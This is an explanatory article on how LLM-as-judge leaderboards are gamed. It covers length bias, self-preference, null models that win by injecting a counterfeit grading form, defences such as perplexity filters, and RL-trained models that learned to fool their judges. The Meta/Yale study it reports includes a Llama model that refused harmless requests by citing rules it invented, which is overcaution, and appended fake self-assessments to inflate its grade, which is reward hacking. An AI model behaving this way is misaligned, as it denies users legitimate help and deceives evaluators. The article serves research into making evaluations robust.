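In Gemma, by contrast, SimPO raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score from 40.8 to 59.1 and the AlpacaEval score by 21 points, while mathematics went from 87.4% to 88.0% and MMLU from 72.7% to 72.2%. A model can therefore score highly with the judge without forgetting. Gemma also learned little that the mathematics test and MMLU measure, so its gains must come from something else, such as how it organises an answer or chooses what to include.

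TruthfulQA scores rose in all five Mistral and Llama runs, which is harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues suspect that UltraFeedback contains examples that emphasise truthfulness. If so, the rise is a real effect of training, but it comes from the choice of data and does not show that following a judge's preferences makes models more truthful in general.

### Merging several answers

Some entries raised their scores without training a new model. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a system in which six open models answer a question and another model combines their answers into one. The system can repeat this process on the combined answers.

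| System | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| Three layers | 65.1% | 59.8% |
| Three layers, with GPT-4o writing the final answer | 65.7% | 78.7% |

Using GPT-4o for the last step raised the raw win rate by 19 points but the length-controlled win rate by less than one point. Most of the system's advantage over single models remained after correcting for length. Even without GPT-4o, the system scored higher than GPT-4o alone.

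Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, questioned whether the mixture needed different models. In their method, Self-MoA, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat merged six answers from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of the open models. This scored 65.7% with length control, compared with 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of all six models and 53.1% for WizardLM alone.

They then applied it to the two strongest Gemma models on the leaderboard. Each model wrote four answers to every question and merged them itself. The SimPO model's score rose from 72.4% to 75%. The WPO model's score rose from 76.7% to 78.5%, which put it first among the entries that were not deliberate attacks. These gains are less than twice the typical standard error, so chance may account for part of them.

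Merging can combine material from several drafts in the final answer and, unlike best-of-n, doesn't need a reward model to choose a winner. It may improve correctness as well as style. Li, Lin and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers, using three smaller models and choosing the best one for each subject.

| Test | Best single model | Six answers merged |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, corrected subset | 66.2% | 69.0% |
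| CRUX, predicting what code does | 49.5% | 52.6% |
| MATH, competition problems | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Merging added about three points in two tests and almost nothing in the third. The mathematics test used only three answers because the model could not read more text at once. These results make it plausible that the merged Gemma answers were somewhat better, but none of the tests used the Gemma models.

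The Self-MoA entries on the leaderboard generated four drafts and a final answer for every question, so they took several times as much computation to run as a single model. *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source Models* proposes training one model on the combined answers, which would avoid repeating the whole process for each question.

### What people thought of the same models

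Human votes are the clearest test of whether a higher score from the judge reflects better answers. In September 2024, after finishing development, Meng and colleagues submitted their Gemma model to Chatbot Arena. It ranked 25th, above the original Gemma at 36th and every other model with fewer than ten billion parameters. The voters had no part in the training or the choice of settings, so this is good evidence that people preferred the new model's answers.

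The Chatbot Arena votes do not support the size of the model's lead on AlpacaEval. The model ranked near the top of AlpacaEval, with a length-controlled win rate 17 points above that of the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but 24 models ranked above it on Chatbot Arena. This gap may partly reflect AlpacaEval's mostly simple instructions, which should help a small model with a good style, and Chatbot Arena's inclusion of strong models that nobody had tuned for AlpacaEval. The judge was right about the direction of the change, but it overstated how much the nine-billion-parameter model had gained on larger ones.

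The 11-place rise in ordinary votes could also come partly from better-organised answers or more formatting, since human voters have such preferences too. Meng and colleagues do not report a style-controlled rank.

The role of style is easier to see with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which NVIDIA released in October 2024 and promoted with its results on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. On LMArena's Arena-Hard-Auto, its average grade was 0.715 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.714 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of the same month. With style control, however, Nemotron fell 15 points behind Claude.

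People's votes show a similar pattern. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of the Chatbot Arena table from mid-2025, includes an NVIDIA model with a Llama 3.1 licence, very probably this one. The table below compares it with two other models that had the same score from ordinary votes. The last column appears to be the rank with style control.

| Developer | Score from votes | Rank | Rank with style control |
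|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1286 | 52nd | 76th |
| Meta | 1286 | 55th | 39th |
| Anthropic | 1286 | 56th | 36th |

Before the adjustment, voters rated the three models equally. Afterwards, NVIDIA's Nemotron ranked more than 35 places below the other two, which suggests that length and markdown accounted for more of its popularity than of theirs. The ranks themselves are low because many newer models had joined by then, so they are a poor measure of how good Nemotron was in October 2024.

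Human voters responded to the same qualities as the automatic judge, so this isn't simply a case of a model fooling the judge. Nemotron's style was a real improvement for anyone who finds longer, better-formatted answers more useful, but it was a poor guide to how the model would compare with Claude on substance.

The public evidence on the Gemma models and Nemotron does not point to misconduct. Training a model to write answers that people or reward models prefer is a normal part of development, and using a leaderboard to choose between versions is allowed unless the leaderboard forbids it. It would be different if a submitter had trained on the leaderboard's questions or misdescribed how an entry produced its answers. Meng and colleagues published their recipe, reported the losses in mathematics and submitted their best model to a human test. Blendax's score can't be assessed in the same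 way because it is unclear how its developer built the entry or whether people preferred its answers.

### Answers like the judge's own

A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. AlpacaEval's maintainers suspected this early, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 did noticeably better with GPT-4 as the judge than with Claude. Dubois and colleagues tested this by having three models judge the same answers. GPT-4 Preview was the reference model for every judge, so its score is 50%. Each row gives one judge's win rates for the other four models.

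| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Preview's answers to its own, and Mistral Large ranked itself third. Dubois and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards their own answers, but that this bias is often smaller than the differences between models.

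The scores still changed considerably with the judge. Mistral Large gave itself 45.5%, about 13 points more than GPT-4 Preview gave it and 17 more than Claude did. But it gave every model high scores, so the gap between it and Claude 3 Opus is a better measure. Mistral trailed by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Preview was the judge, 15.1 when Claude was and 2.0 when Mistral was. Each of the two models did better relative to the other when it was the judge. The ranking stayed the same because the models were far enough apart, which is often not true of neighbours on a leaderboard.

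The maintainers left this bias uncorrected. According to the AlpacaEval documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, they considered it less serious than length bias because it mainly affected one model, the judge itself. Fine-tuning another model on the judge's answers did not seem to raise its win rate as much. Dubois and colleagues point out that a regression can include terms for other biases, so similarity to the judge could in principle be added. This would be harder than counting characters, because someone first has to define similarity.

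The maintainers' argument was harder to defend for the WPO entry. GPT-4 Turbo supplied one of the six candidate answers for each training prompt, and a GPT-4 Turbo model also wrote AlpacaEval's reference answers and judged the results. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2025) is about cases like this, where the judge is related to the model that produced an entry's training data. Even if the entrant copies no benchmark answers, a model can pick up the judge's habits from answers to other questions.

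Comparing the two Gemma models gives a rough estimate of how much imitating the judge's family could have raised scores. Both started from Gemma-2-9B-it and used ArmoRM's rankings, but only the WPO model had GPT-4 Turbo's answers in its training data. The original model scored 51.1%, the SimPO model 72.4% and the WPO model 76.7%. The SimPO model therefore gained about 21 points without GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and the WPO model gained about four more. Those four points include the effects of a different training method, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers may also have been better examples. Direct imitation of the judge's family was therefore probably a minor part of the rise in length-controlled scores.

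The raw win rates differed more, at 77.8% for WPO and 65.9% for SimPO. The length correction removed most of this difference, so longer answers are a more likely cause than a resemblance to GPT-4 Turbo.

This comparison can't detect preferences that ArmoRM and GPT-4 Turbo share, because both Gemma models learned from ArmoRM's rankings. Dubois and colleagues' three-judge test doesn't help either, since it predates these entries. A better check would be to have Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large grade the two Gemma models and the original. If the gains shrank sharply under an unrelated judge, part of what the models had learned would be specific to GPT-4 Turbo.

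## Constant answers that won: the null model experiments

The entries in the previous sections all came from models that generated answers to the questions. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how high an entry could score without responding to the questions at all. They presented the work as a talk at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in April 2025. The group worked mainly at Sea AI Lab in Singapore and is separate from the Berkeley team behind MT-Bench, whose first author is also called Zheng.

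Their entries were null models, programs that return the same fixed text whatever the question. One example would be a program that replied "Hello" to all 805 AlpacaEval instructions. A null model has no trained parameters. The researchers assume that people would never prefer such a reply to a real answer. They did not test this with people, but the assumption is hard to dispute.

When longer or better formatted answers raise a model's score, it is often unclear how much of the increase reflects a real improvement. By contrast, a null model's answers are useless, so nearly all of its win rate is error.

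### What the attacker could see

The researchers assumed a cheater with limited access. The cheater could send text to the judge through its public interface and read the result, but could not inspect the judge's parameters and had no access to the test questions. The cheater also knew the grading form, the fixed text into which each leaderboard inserts the question and the answers, because all three leaderboards publish theirs.

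Someone gaming AlpacaEval would not face the last restriction, because its instructions are public. The restriction makes the result more worrying, because a text that wins on instructions its author has never seen would also win on a leaderboard that kept its instructions secret.

The judge for all three benchmarks was GPT-4 Preview (11/06), the model that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses.

### Asking for a good grade

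The researchers first had ChatGPT write texts to persuade the judge, and submitted them as null models. Some of the texts they list are simply orders to choose that response. Others are claims that the response is accurate and complete, or that it follows the latest grading guidelines.

These texts failed, with win rates below 1%. The best of the four examples with a published score reached 0.6% after length control. GPT-4 Turbo evidently identified them as bad answers. An automated search for a string of words that would sway the judge without any further structure also failed.

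The researchers then adapted three published attacks on judges to the null-model setting, and these scored between 0.0% and 0.6%. This was a hard test for the attacks, some of which were designed to improve the grade of a real answer. One also needs access to the judge's internal calculations, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-4 Turbo, so the researchers replaced that part with random search.

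### Imitating the grading form

The text that succeeded did not argue for a good grade. It imitated the grading form.

A judge receives its task, the question and the answers as one piece of text. Headings and punctuation mark where each answer starts and stops, but an entrant can put the same markers inside an answer. The null model's text looked like the end of its own answer followed by a new comparison, with a different question and different answers. GPT-4 Turbo apparently mistook the fake comparison for the real one. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection, because the model treats text that should only be data as part of its instructions.

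The attack also exploited position bias, since GPT-4 Turbo tends to choose the first of two equal answers. When the null model's text came second, the prompt appeared to contain two identical answers, and the counterfeit labels turned a choice of the first into a vote for the null model. When the text came first, the reference model's real answer appeared to be a response to the counterfeit question and did not fit it, so the null model won again. Because the text worked in both positions, AlpacaEval's random ordering gave no protection.

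The researchers inferred this explanation from the judge's choices because they could not inspect GPT-4 Turbo's internal workings. Their best evidence comes from simpler versions of the text, which copied less of the form.

| How much of the form the text imitated | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 16.9% | 5.8% |
| More | 38.8% | 18.3% |
| Full version | 76.8% | 59.5% |

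If a few odd words had been enough to confuse the judge, the simpler versions should have done nearly as well.

Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench use different judging templates, so the attack needed a separate imitation of each. MT-Bench's judge grades one answer at a time, so position bias cannot explain the null model's score there. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge is supposed to write its own answer before comparing the other two. This step did not stop the attack, though it should make an irrelevant answer easier to spot.

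### Scores after an automated search

The researchers improved the handwritten text by adding a string of mostly meaningless fragments. A program tuned the string on questions from the UltraFeedback dataset, changing it at random and keeping each change that made the judge more likely to choose the null model.

The program measured progress with −log *p*, where *p* is the judge's probability of choosing the null model. This value is 4.6 when *p* is 1% and 0.1 when *p* is 90%. Because the measure uses probabilities, the program could detect a small improvement even when the null model lost the comparison.

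The table compares the null models with the best scores recorded before 1 October 2024.

| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified entry | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6 | 8.96 |
| Best community entry | 78.5% | 77.6% | – | – |
| Null model, handwritten text | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Null model, after search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0 | 9.55 |

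On AlpacaEval, the handwritten text alone beat the best verified entry, GPT-4o, by 19 points. The search increased the lead to 29 points, and the judge then preferred the null model in 84% of comparisons, or about 676 of 805.

The null model tied for first place on Arena-Hard-Auto, since its confidence interval (81.9 to 84.5) overlaps with that of the best verified entry (80.7 to 84.6). By November 2024, four models on the leaderboard had passed the record with scores above 83.

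The MT-Bench scores are harder to compare. The null model's 9.55 covers only the first of the two turns, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The 8.96 comes from a leaderboard LMSYS published in June 2023, before GPT-4 Turbo existed, so an older judge must have given it. GPT-4 Turbo seems to be stricter, since it gave Meng and colleagues' Llama model a lower MT-Bench score than the older judge did, so the change of judge probably doesn't explain the null model's lead.

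### Why the length correction helped the null model

Length control raised the handwritten text's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8% and the searched text's by almost 10 points. Zheng, Pang and colleagues attribute this to the texts being short and conclude that AlpacaEval can also be cheated through length.

A null model's text never changes, so the length difference between its output and the reference answer varies only with the reference. If the null model did worse against longer references, AlpacaEval's regression would attribute those losses to length and compensate for them. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, which could have written more, but the corrected score has no useful meaning for a fixed text that ignores the question.

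The penalty that Dubois and colleagues had added after their truncation test did not prevent the null models' gains.

Length control was still only a small part of the problem. The null model's raw win rate was 76.9%, less than a point behind the best community entry's 77.6%, and length control turned this near tie into a lead of eight points. The regression takes the judge's preferences as given, so it cannot detect whether the judge compared the right answers.

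The researchers do not report a style-controlled score for Arena-Hard-Auto. Style control would probably have raised the null model's score there too, because its 205-token answer was about half as long as the reference model's average answer.

### Other judges

To test whether the weakness was specific to GPT-4 Turbo, the researchers repeated the AlpacaEval experiment with four open models as judges. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the usual reference answers. It includes real answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to show how each judge graded an honest entry.

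| Judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo, real answers | Null model, handwritten text | Null model, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.1% | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.5% | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.8% | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 43.9% | 0.1% | 95.3% |

The handwritten text failed with all four judges, but the search found text that fooled them all. By the usual test, Llama 3 70B was a good judge. It agreed with the majority of annotators on 68.8% of AlpacaEval's human-labelled comparisons, almost exactly as often as the original GPT-4 judge. Yet it gave a null model a 95% win rate. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it will handle an answer written to mislead it.

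The researchers also ran the search directly on AlpacaEval's test questions. This raised the null model's score to 99.8% with the smaller Llama judge and 99.4% with the larger one. Keeping the questions secret would therefore have lowered its scores by only about four points.

In another test, they appended the misleading text to GPT-3.5 Turbo's real answers instead of submitting it alone, and the win rate rose above 90% with both Llama judges. A cheater would be more likely to use this version because the entry would still respond to each question, and someone who read only the beginning might notice nothing wrong.

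Zheng, Pang and colleagues suggest that the handwritten text failed with the Llama judges because those models follow instructions less well than GPT-4 Turbo. If so, a judge has to be good at following a form to be misled by a fake one. Using each judge's own AlpacaEval score as a rough measure of this ability, they found that the text generally worked better on stronger judges. It scored 76.8% with GPT-4 Turbo, 13.5% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 3% with each of the four open models.

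This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers had written the text for GPT-4 Turbo, so it may have suited that model in particular. The larger Llama judge also gave it a lower score than the smaller one did, although the text made the larger model more likely to choose the null model in one of the two orders. A weaker judge is also no safer if an attacker can run a search against it.

A 2026 survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that larger judges can also be less robust because they more often solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the answer they were given. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that switching to a more capable judge may not make a leaderboard harder to cheat.

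Tuning a text to one judge can make it useless against another. The text tuned by search scored 86.5% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge but only 0.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the handwritten version scored 13.5%. A leaderboard that regraded its top entries with an unrelated judge would probably have exposed this text. An attacker who knew about the second judge could try to tune a text to both, but the researchers did not attempt this.

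### Defences

The researchers tested several defences with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, using the handwritten text.

| Defence | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Reminder to put the first instruction first | 62.5% | 42.6% |
| Random changes to a block of 20% of characters | 28.9% | 16.8% |
| Random replacement of 20% of characters | 0.1% | 0.0% |
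| Random insertion of 20% more characters | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens w_1 to w_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent prose scores low and gibberish scores high, so a filter can reject entries above a threshold.

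The researchers used GPT-2, a small older model, and measured perplexity in windows of 32 tokens so that a short burst of gibberish would not be averaged out. They set the threshold at the highest value found in the reference model's answers, so none of those could fail. The handwritten text passed and its score did not change, which is unsurprising because it copies a form and is therefore orderly.

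The version found by search contains strings of unrelated fragments, so it should be easier to catch. The researchers conclude that the filter is insufficient, but they report a win rate under the filter only for the handwritten text. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but would also reject some honest answers.

The reminder, a sentence in the judge's instructions that gave priority to the first instruction, helped a little. The null model's raw score fell below GPT-4o's 51.3%, but its length-controlled score was still five points above GPT-4o's.

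Randomly altering characters was much more effective because it damaged the counterfeit form, but it also ruined honest entries. When the researchers altered just 1.25% of the characters in GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell almost to zero. The judge was probably comparing answers full of typos with clean reference answers. Damaging both answers equally might be fairer, but the researchers do not report testing this.

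Using Llama 3 8B as the judge, the researchers tested one more defence, in which a leaderboard keeps its grading form secret and publishes only paraphrases of it. They had ChatGPT write four paraphrases and ran the search on those, without the official form. The resulting text still scored 92.1% on the official form, compared with 95.4% when the search used that form.

Paraphrasing is therefore a poor defence, at least for this judge. The four versions changed the wording of the form but kept its layout and the labels for the two answers. The experiment is weaker evidence of how well a secret form with a different layout would work, and the researchers did not repeat it with GPT-4 Turbo.

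A much simpler check, a script that looks for repeated answers, would have caught the null models at once because they give the same answer to every question. It would have missed the version appended to GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers unless it also looked for long passages repeated across answers. A cheater could then vary the wording to avoid detection. The researchers warn that a determined adversary could use a language model to write subtler texts, but they do not demonstrate this.

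### What the result says about real entries

The null models show that a high AlpacaEval score alone cannot establish that an entry answered the questions well. Before this experiment, it was reasonable to assume that the top entries had done so, even if length or style had inflated their scores. AlpacaEval controlled for length, randomized the order of answers and correlated highly with human votes on Chatbot Arena, yet a program that gave the same answer to every question came first. The correlation could not have revealed the problem, because it was calculated from models that wrote ordinary answers.

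The null model won because its output led the judge to compare the wrong texts. This differs from a preference for long or well-formatted answers, which people share to some extent and which affects the judge while it compares the answers it is supposed to compare. When GPT-4 Turbo treated irrelevant text as an answer, as it did with the persuasive texts, it rejected that text almost every time. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 Turbo cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

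The experiments are also not evidence that developers had cheated in this way. Zheng, Pang and colleagues made all the entries themselves, describe the work mainly as a proof of concept and accuse no one. Anyone who read a null model's answers would see that something was wrong. At least one of the high-scoring community models, the SimPO version of Gemma, also did well in Chatbot Arena, where people vote and a text that works only on a language model judge would have lost.

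A maintainer who reruns a model with a surprising score and gets the same score confirms only that the model produces those answers. A null model would pass that test, so someone also has to read the answers.

### Fixed texts against other judges

Earlier in 2024, Raina, Liusie and Gales found in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* that certain short phrases raised the grade of almost any text they were added to. They developed the phrases on a small open model, and some also led larger judges, including ChatGPT, to give the maximum score regardless of the text. Judges that compared two texts were much harder to fool than judges that scored one at a time, which suggested that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto would be safer than MT-Bench. But the null models reached the top of all three, so comparing answers does not protect well enough against a text that imitates the form.

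*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and eight defences on ten judge models and found that no model family was consistently robust.

A judge can accept a reply that contains no answer even when it has been given the correct one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a reply that contained only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase for introducing a solution. On one general set of questions, Llama 3 70B marked one such phrase correct 73% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. Zhao and colleagues found the problem by accident while training a model with rewards from a judge. The model stopped solving problems and began to write only these opening phrases, because the judge kept marking them correct.

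## Models trained against a judge that learned to deceive it

Zhao and colleagues' model learned to exploit a weakness in its judge during training, without anyone pointing it out. Other researchers have since studied how this happens, and one group produced a small model that scored alongside the best models on a newer version of Arena-Hard.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, gets a score for each one and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. When a judge supplies the scores, an answer it overrates has the same effect on training as one that deserves the same score.

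Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer *i*, with score r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a judge gives seven of eight answers a 5 and mistakenly gives the eighth a 9. The eighth answer has an advantage of about 2.6, and the others have one of −0.4. The model will now write similar answers more often, which gives the judge more chances to repeat its mistake.

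The model must first write, by chance, an answer that fools the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) links the exploitation of a judge's errors to how often this happens. If a model writes a certain kind of empty answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, one answer in 250 earns an undeserved reward. A long training run scores many thousands of answers, so the model would earn this reward many times.

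The preference-optimized entries on AlpacaEval had fewer such chances because their developers ranked answers only once or a few times, whereas with GRPO the judge keeps scoring new answers as the model changes.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. The judges saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps, tested on 200 problems it had not trained on.

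| Judge used in training | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy ended at 32%, so the judges' mistakes, not the training method, caused the large falls. Within the Qwen family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, but even the 7B judge made simple mistakes. It accepted a slightly larger model's solution, which was right until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

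Optimizing against a judge can produce similar results without training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes AI agents that revised themselves using a judge's verdicts. One revision had no meaningful content but matched the judge's phrasing, and it raised the measured pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%.

### Training against judges that reason

Wang's judges were small, and leaderboards use much stronger ones. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is safer to train against.

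The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their "gold-standard" judge. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to eight billion, first learned to imitate the reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote before each score, and were then trained to predict its scores.

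The small judges then supplied the rewards for training three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The models trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts the judges had not trained on. At intervals, each model's small judge and gpt-oss-120b scored its answers to 1,000 further prompts. A model that only exploited its small judge should have scored well with that judge and badly with gpt-oss-120b.

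| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (maximum 100) | Models' scores from the training judge | Models' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | rose to near the maximum | rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with a scoring guide for each prompt | 89.7 | rose to a high level | rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | rose to near the maximum | kept rising |
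| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | rose to near the maximum | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | rose to a high level | fell behind, as with non-reasoning judges |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on existing answers poorly predicted the results of training against that judge. The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the models trained against the 14B judge ended with much lower scores from gpt-oss-120b.

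The reasoning judges had succeeded by the study's planned measure. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested that the models had learned something new. The researchers read more than 100 of the Llama model's answers and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused harmless requests by citing a rule it had made up, and added text made to look like the end of its answer and a favourable assessment of it.

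The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, had missed this, although its instructions already told it to give very low scores to answers written to manipulate the grade and OpenAI had trained it with prompt injection in mind. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times and added rules aimed at this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

### Scores on Arena-Hard

Liu and colleagues next tested the Llama model on Arena-Hard-V2, the successor to the 500-prompt benchmark described earlier. Arena-Hard-V2 has 500 difficult prompts, mostly technical, and 250 for creative writing. GPT-4.1, which had taken no part in the training, compared each answer with one from a reference model.

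They trained a second Llama model, this time against an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. An answer's reward was its win rate against the others in its group. This training took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they did it only for Llama.

| Model | Creative writing, style-controlled | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, style-controlled | Hard prompts, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
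| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, trained on comparisons** | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, trained on single scores** | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 85.9 | 48.5 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8 | 66.7 | 81.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

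The model trained on comparisons came first on both sets before style control and was statistically tied with o3 after it. GPT-4.1 scored this model's answers higher than its own. The study doesn't report Arena-Hard scores for the original Llama-3.1-8B, but these results are unusual even compared with those of Nemotron, a much larger model from the same family.

Style control lowered this model's score by 11 points on the hard prompts, probably because its answers contained so much repetitive extra text. It raised the other model's scores on both sets.

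The model trained on single scores did much worse on hard prompts, where it ranked 17th of 30. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 had to write its own answer first for the hard prompts but not for the others, which may have helped it recognise an unjustified refusal.

The result also depended on the starting model. Versions trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not perform as well, which Liu and colleagues suspect is due to differences between the base models. Training against a reasoning judge can produce a model that deceives a leaderboard, but one successful base model is too little evidence to say how often this happens.

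### Why the deception worked on other judges

None of the trained models received rewards from gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, so they must have learned something that worked on judges in general, or at least on related ones.

The small reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and probably picked up its blind spots along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues left out the stage in which the small judges imitated this reasoning, the models still deceived their training judges but no longer scored well when gpt-oss-120b judged them. Shortening the imitated reasoning from an average of 982 tokens to 43 also made the deception transfer less well.

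The transfer to GPT-4.1 is harder to explain, because Arena-Hard uses different prompts and a different grading form. Part of the explanation may be that judges have difficulty telling an entry's text from the rest of their prompt, which also let the null models succeed. Liu and colleagues reproduce a judgment in which GPT-4.1 treated requirements invented by the Llama model as part of the user's request. Writing its own answer first should have protected the judge, but it wrote that answer to fit the invented requirements and then marked down the reference answer for not meeting them.

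GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same developer, so they may share weaknesses. Arena-Hard-V2 can use Gemini 2.5 as its judge instead, but Liu and colleagues used only GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to pin down and reproduce. They did not test whether the strategy works on a judge from another company.

### What a second judge's agreement is worth

A high score from a second judge would be strong evidence of quality if the two judges made mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this is from the truth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, they calculate an effective number of independent judges,

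n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The errors of ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, choosing the better of two answers 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, these three are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from different companies.

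According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic grader and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the correct labels.

These correlations come from ordinary answers, and nobody knows whether they are higher or lower for answers a model has learned to write for a judge. Either way, training makes the errors that judges share more important. A judge overrates only some ordinary answers, so a second judge that agrees with it is usually right. After enough training, the first judge may overrate nearly every answer the model writes. A second judge then helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake, and gpt-oss-120b made it.

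### A model that writes instructions for another model

A developer can also exploit a judge without retraining the model that answers the questions. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write preambles, extra instructions that a second, unchanged model reads before each question. Cohere's Command R+, which never saw the preambles, judged the second model's answers from 1 to 10 using MT-Bench's grading form, and those scores were the reward for the preamble writer.

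The researchers, from Imperial College London and Cohere, trained on UltraFeedback's questions and tested on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Model answering | Score without preambles | Score with preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| Command R+ | Command R, 35B | 7.83 | 8.18 |
| Command R+ | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | Command R7B | 7.58 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | Command R7B | 6.40 | 6.71 |
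| Claude Haiku | Command R7B | 9.02 | 9.44 |

The preambles also raised scores with three judges not used in training. They worked with other answering models too, though those developed for Llama did little for Command R7B. They transferred less well to Arena-Hard, where Command R7B gained 3.5 points with Command R+ as the judge but only 1.2 with GPT-4, a gain within the variation between runs.

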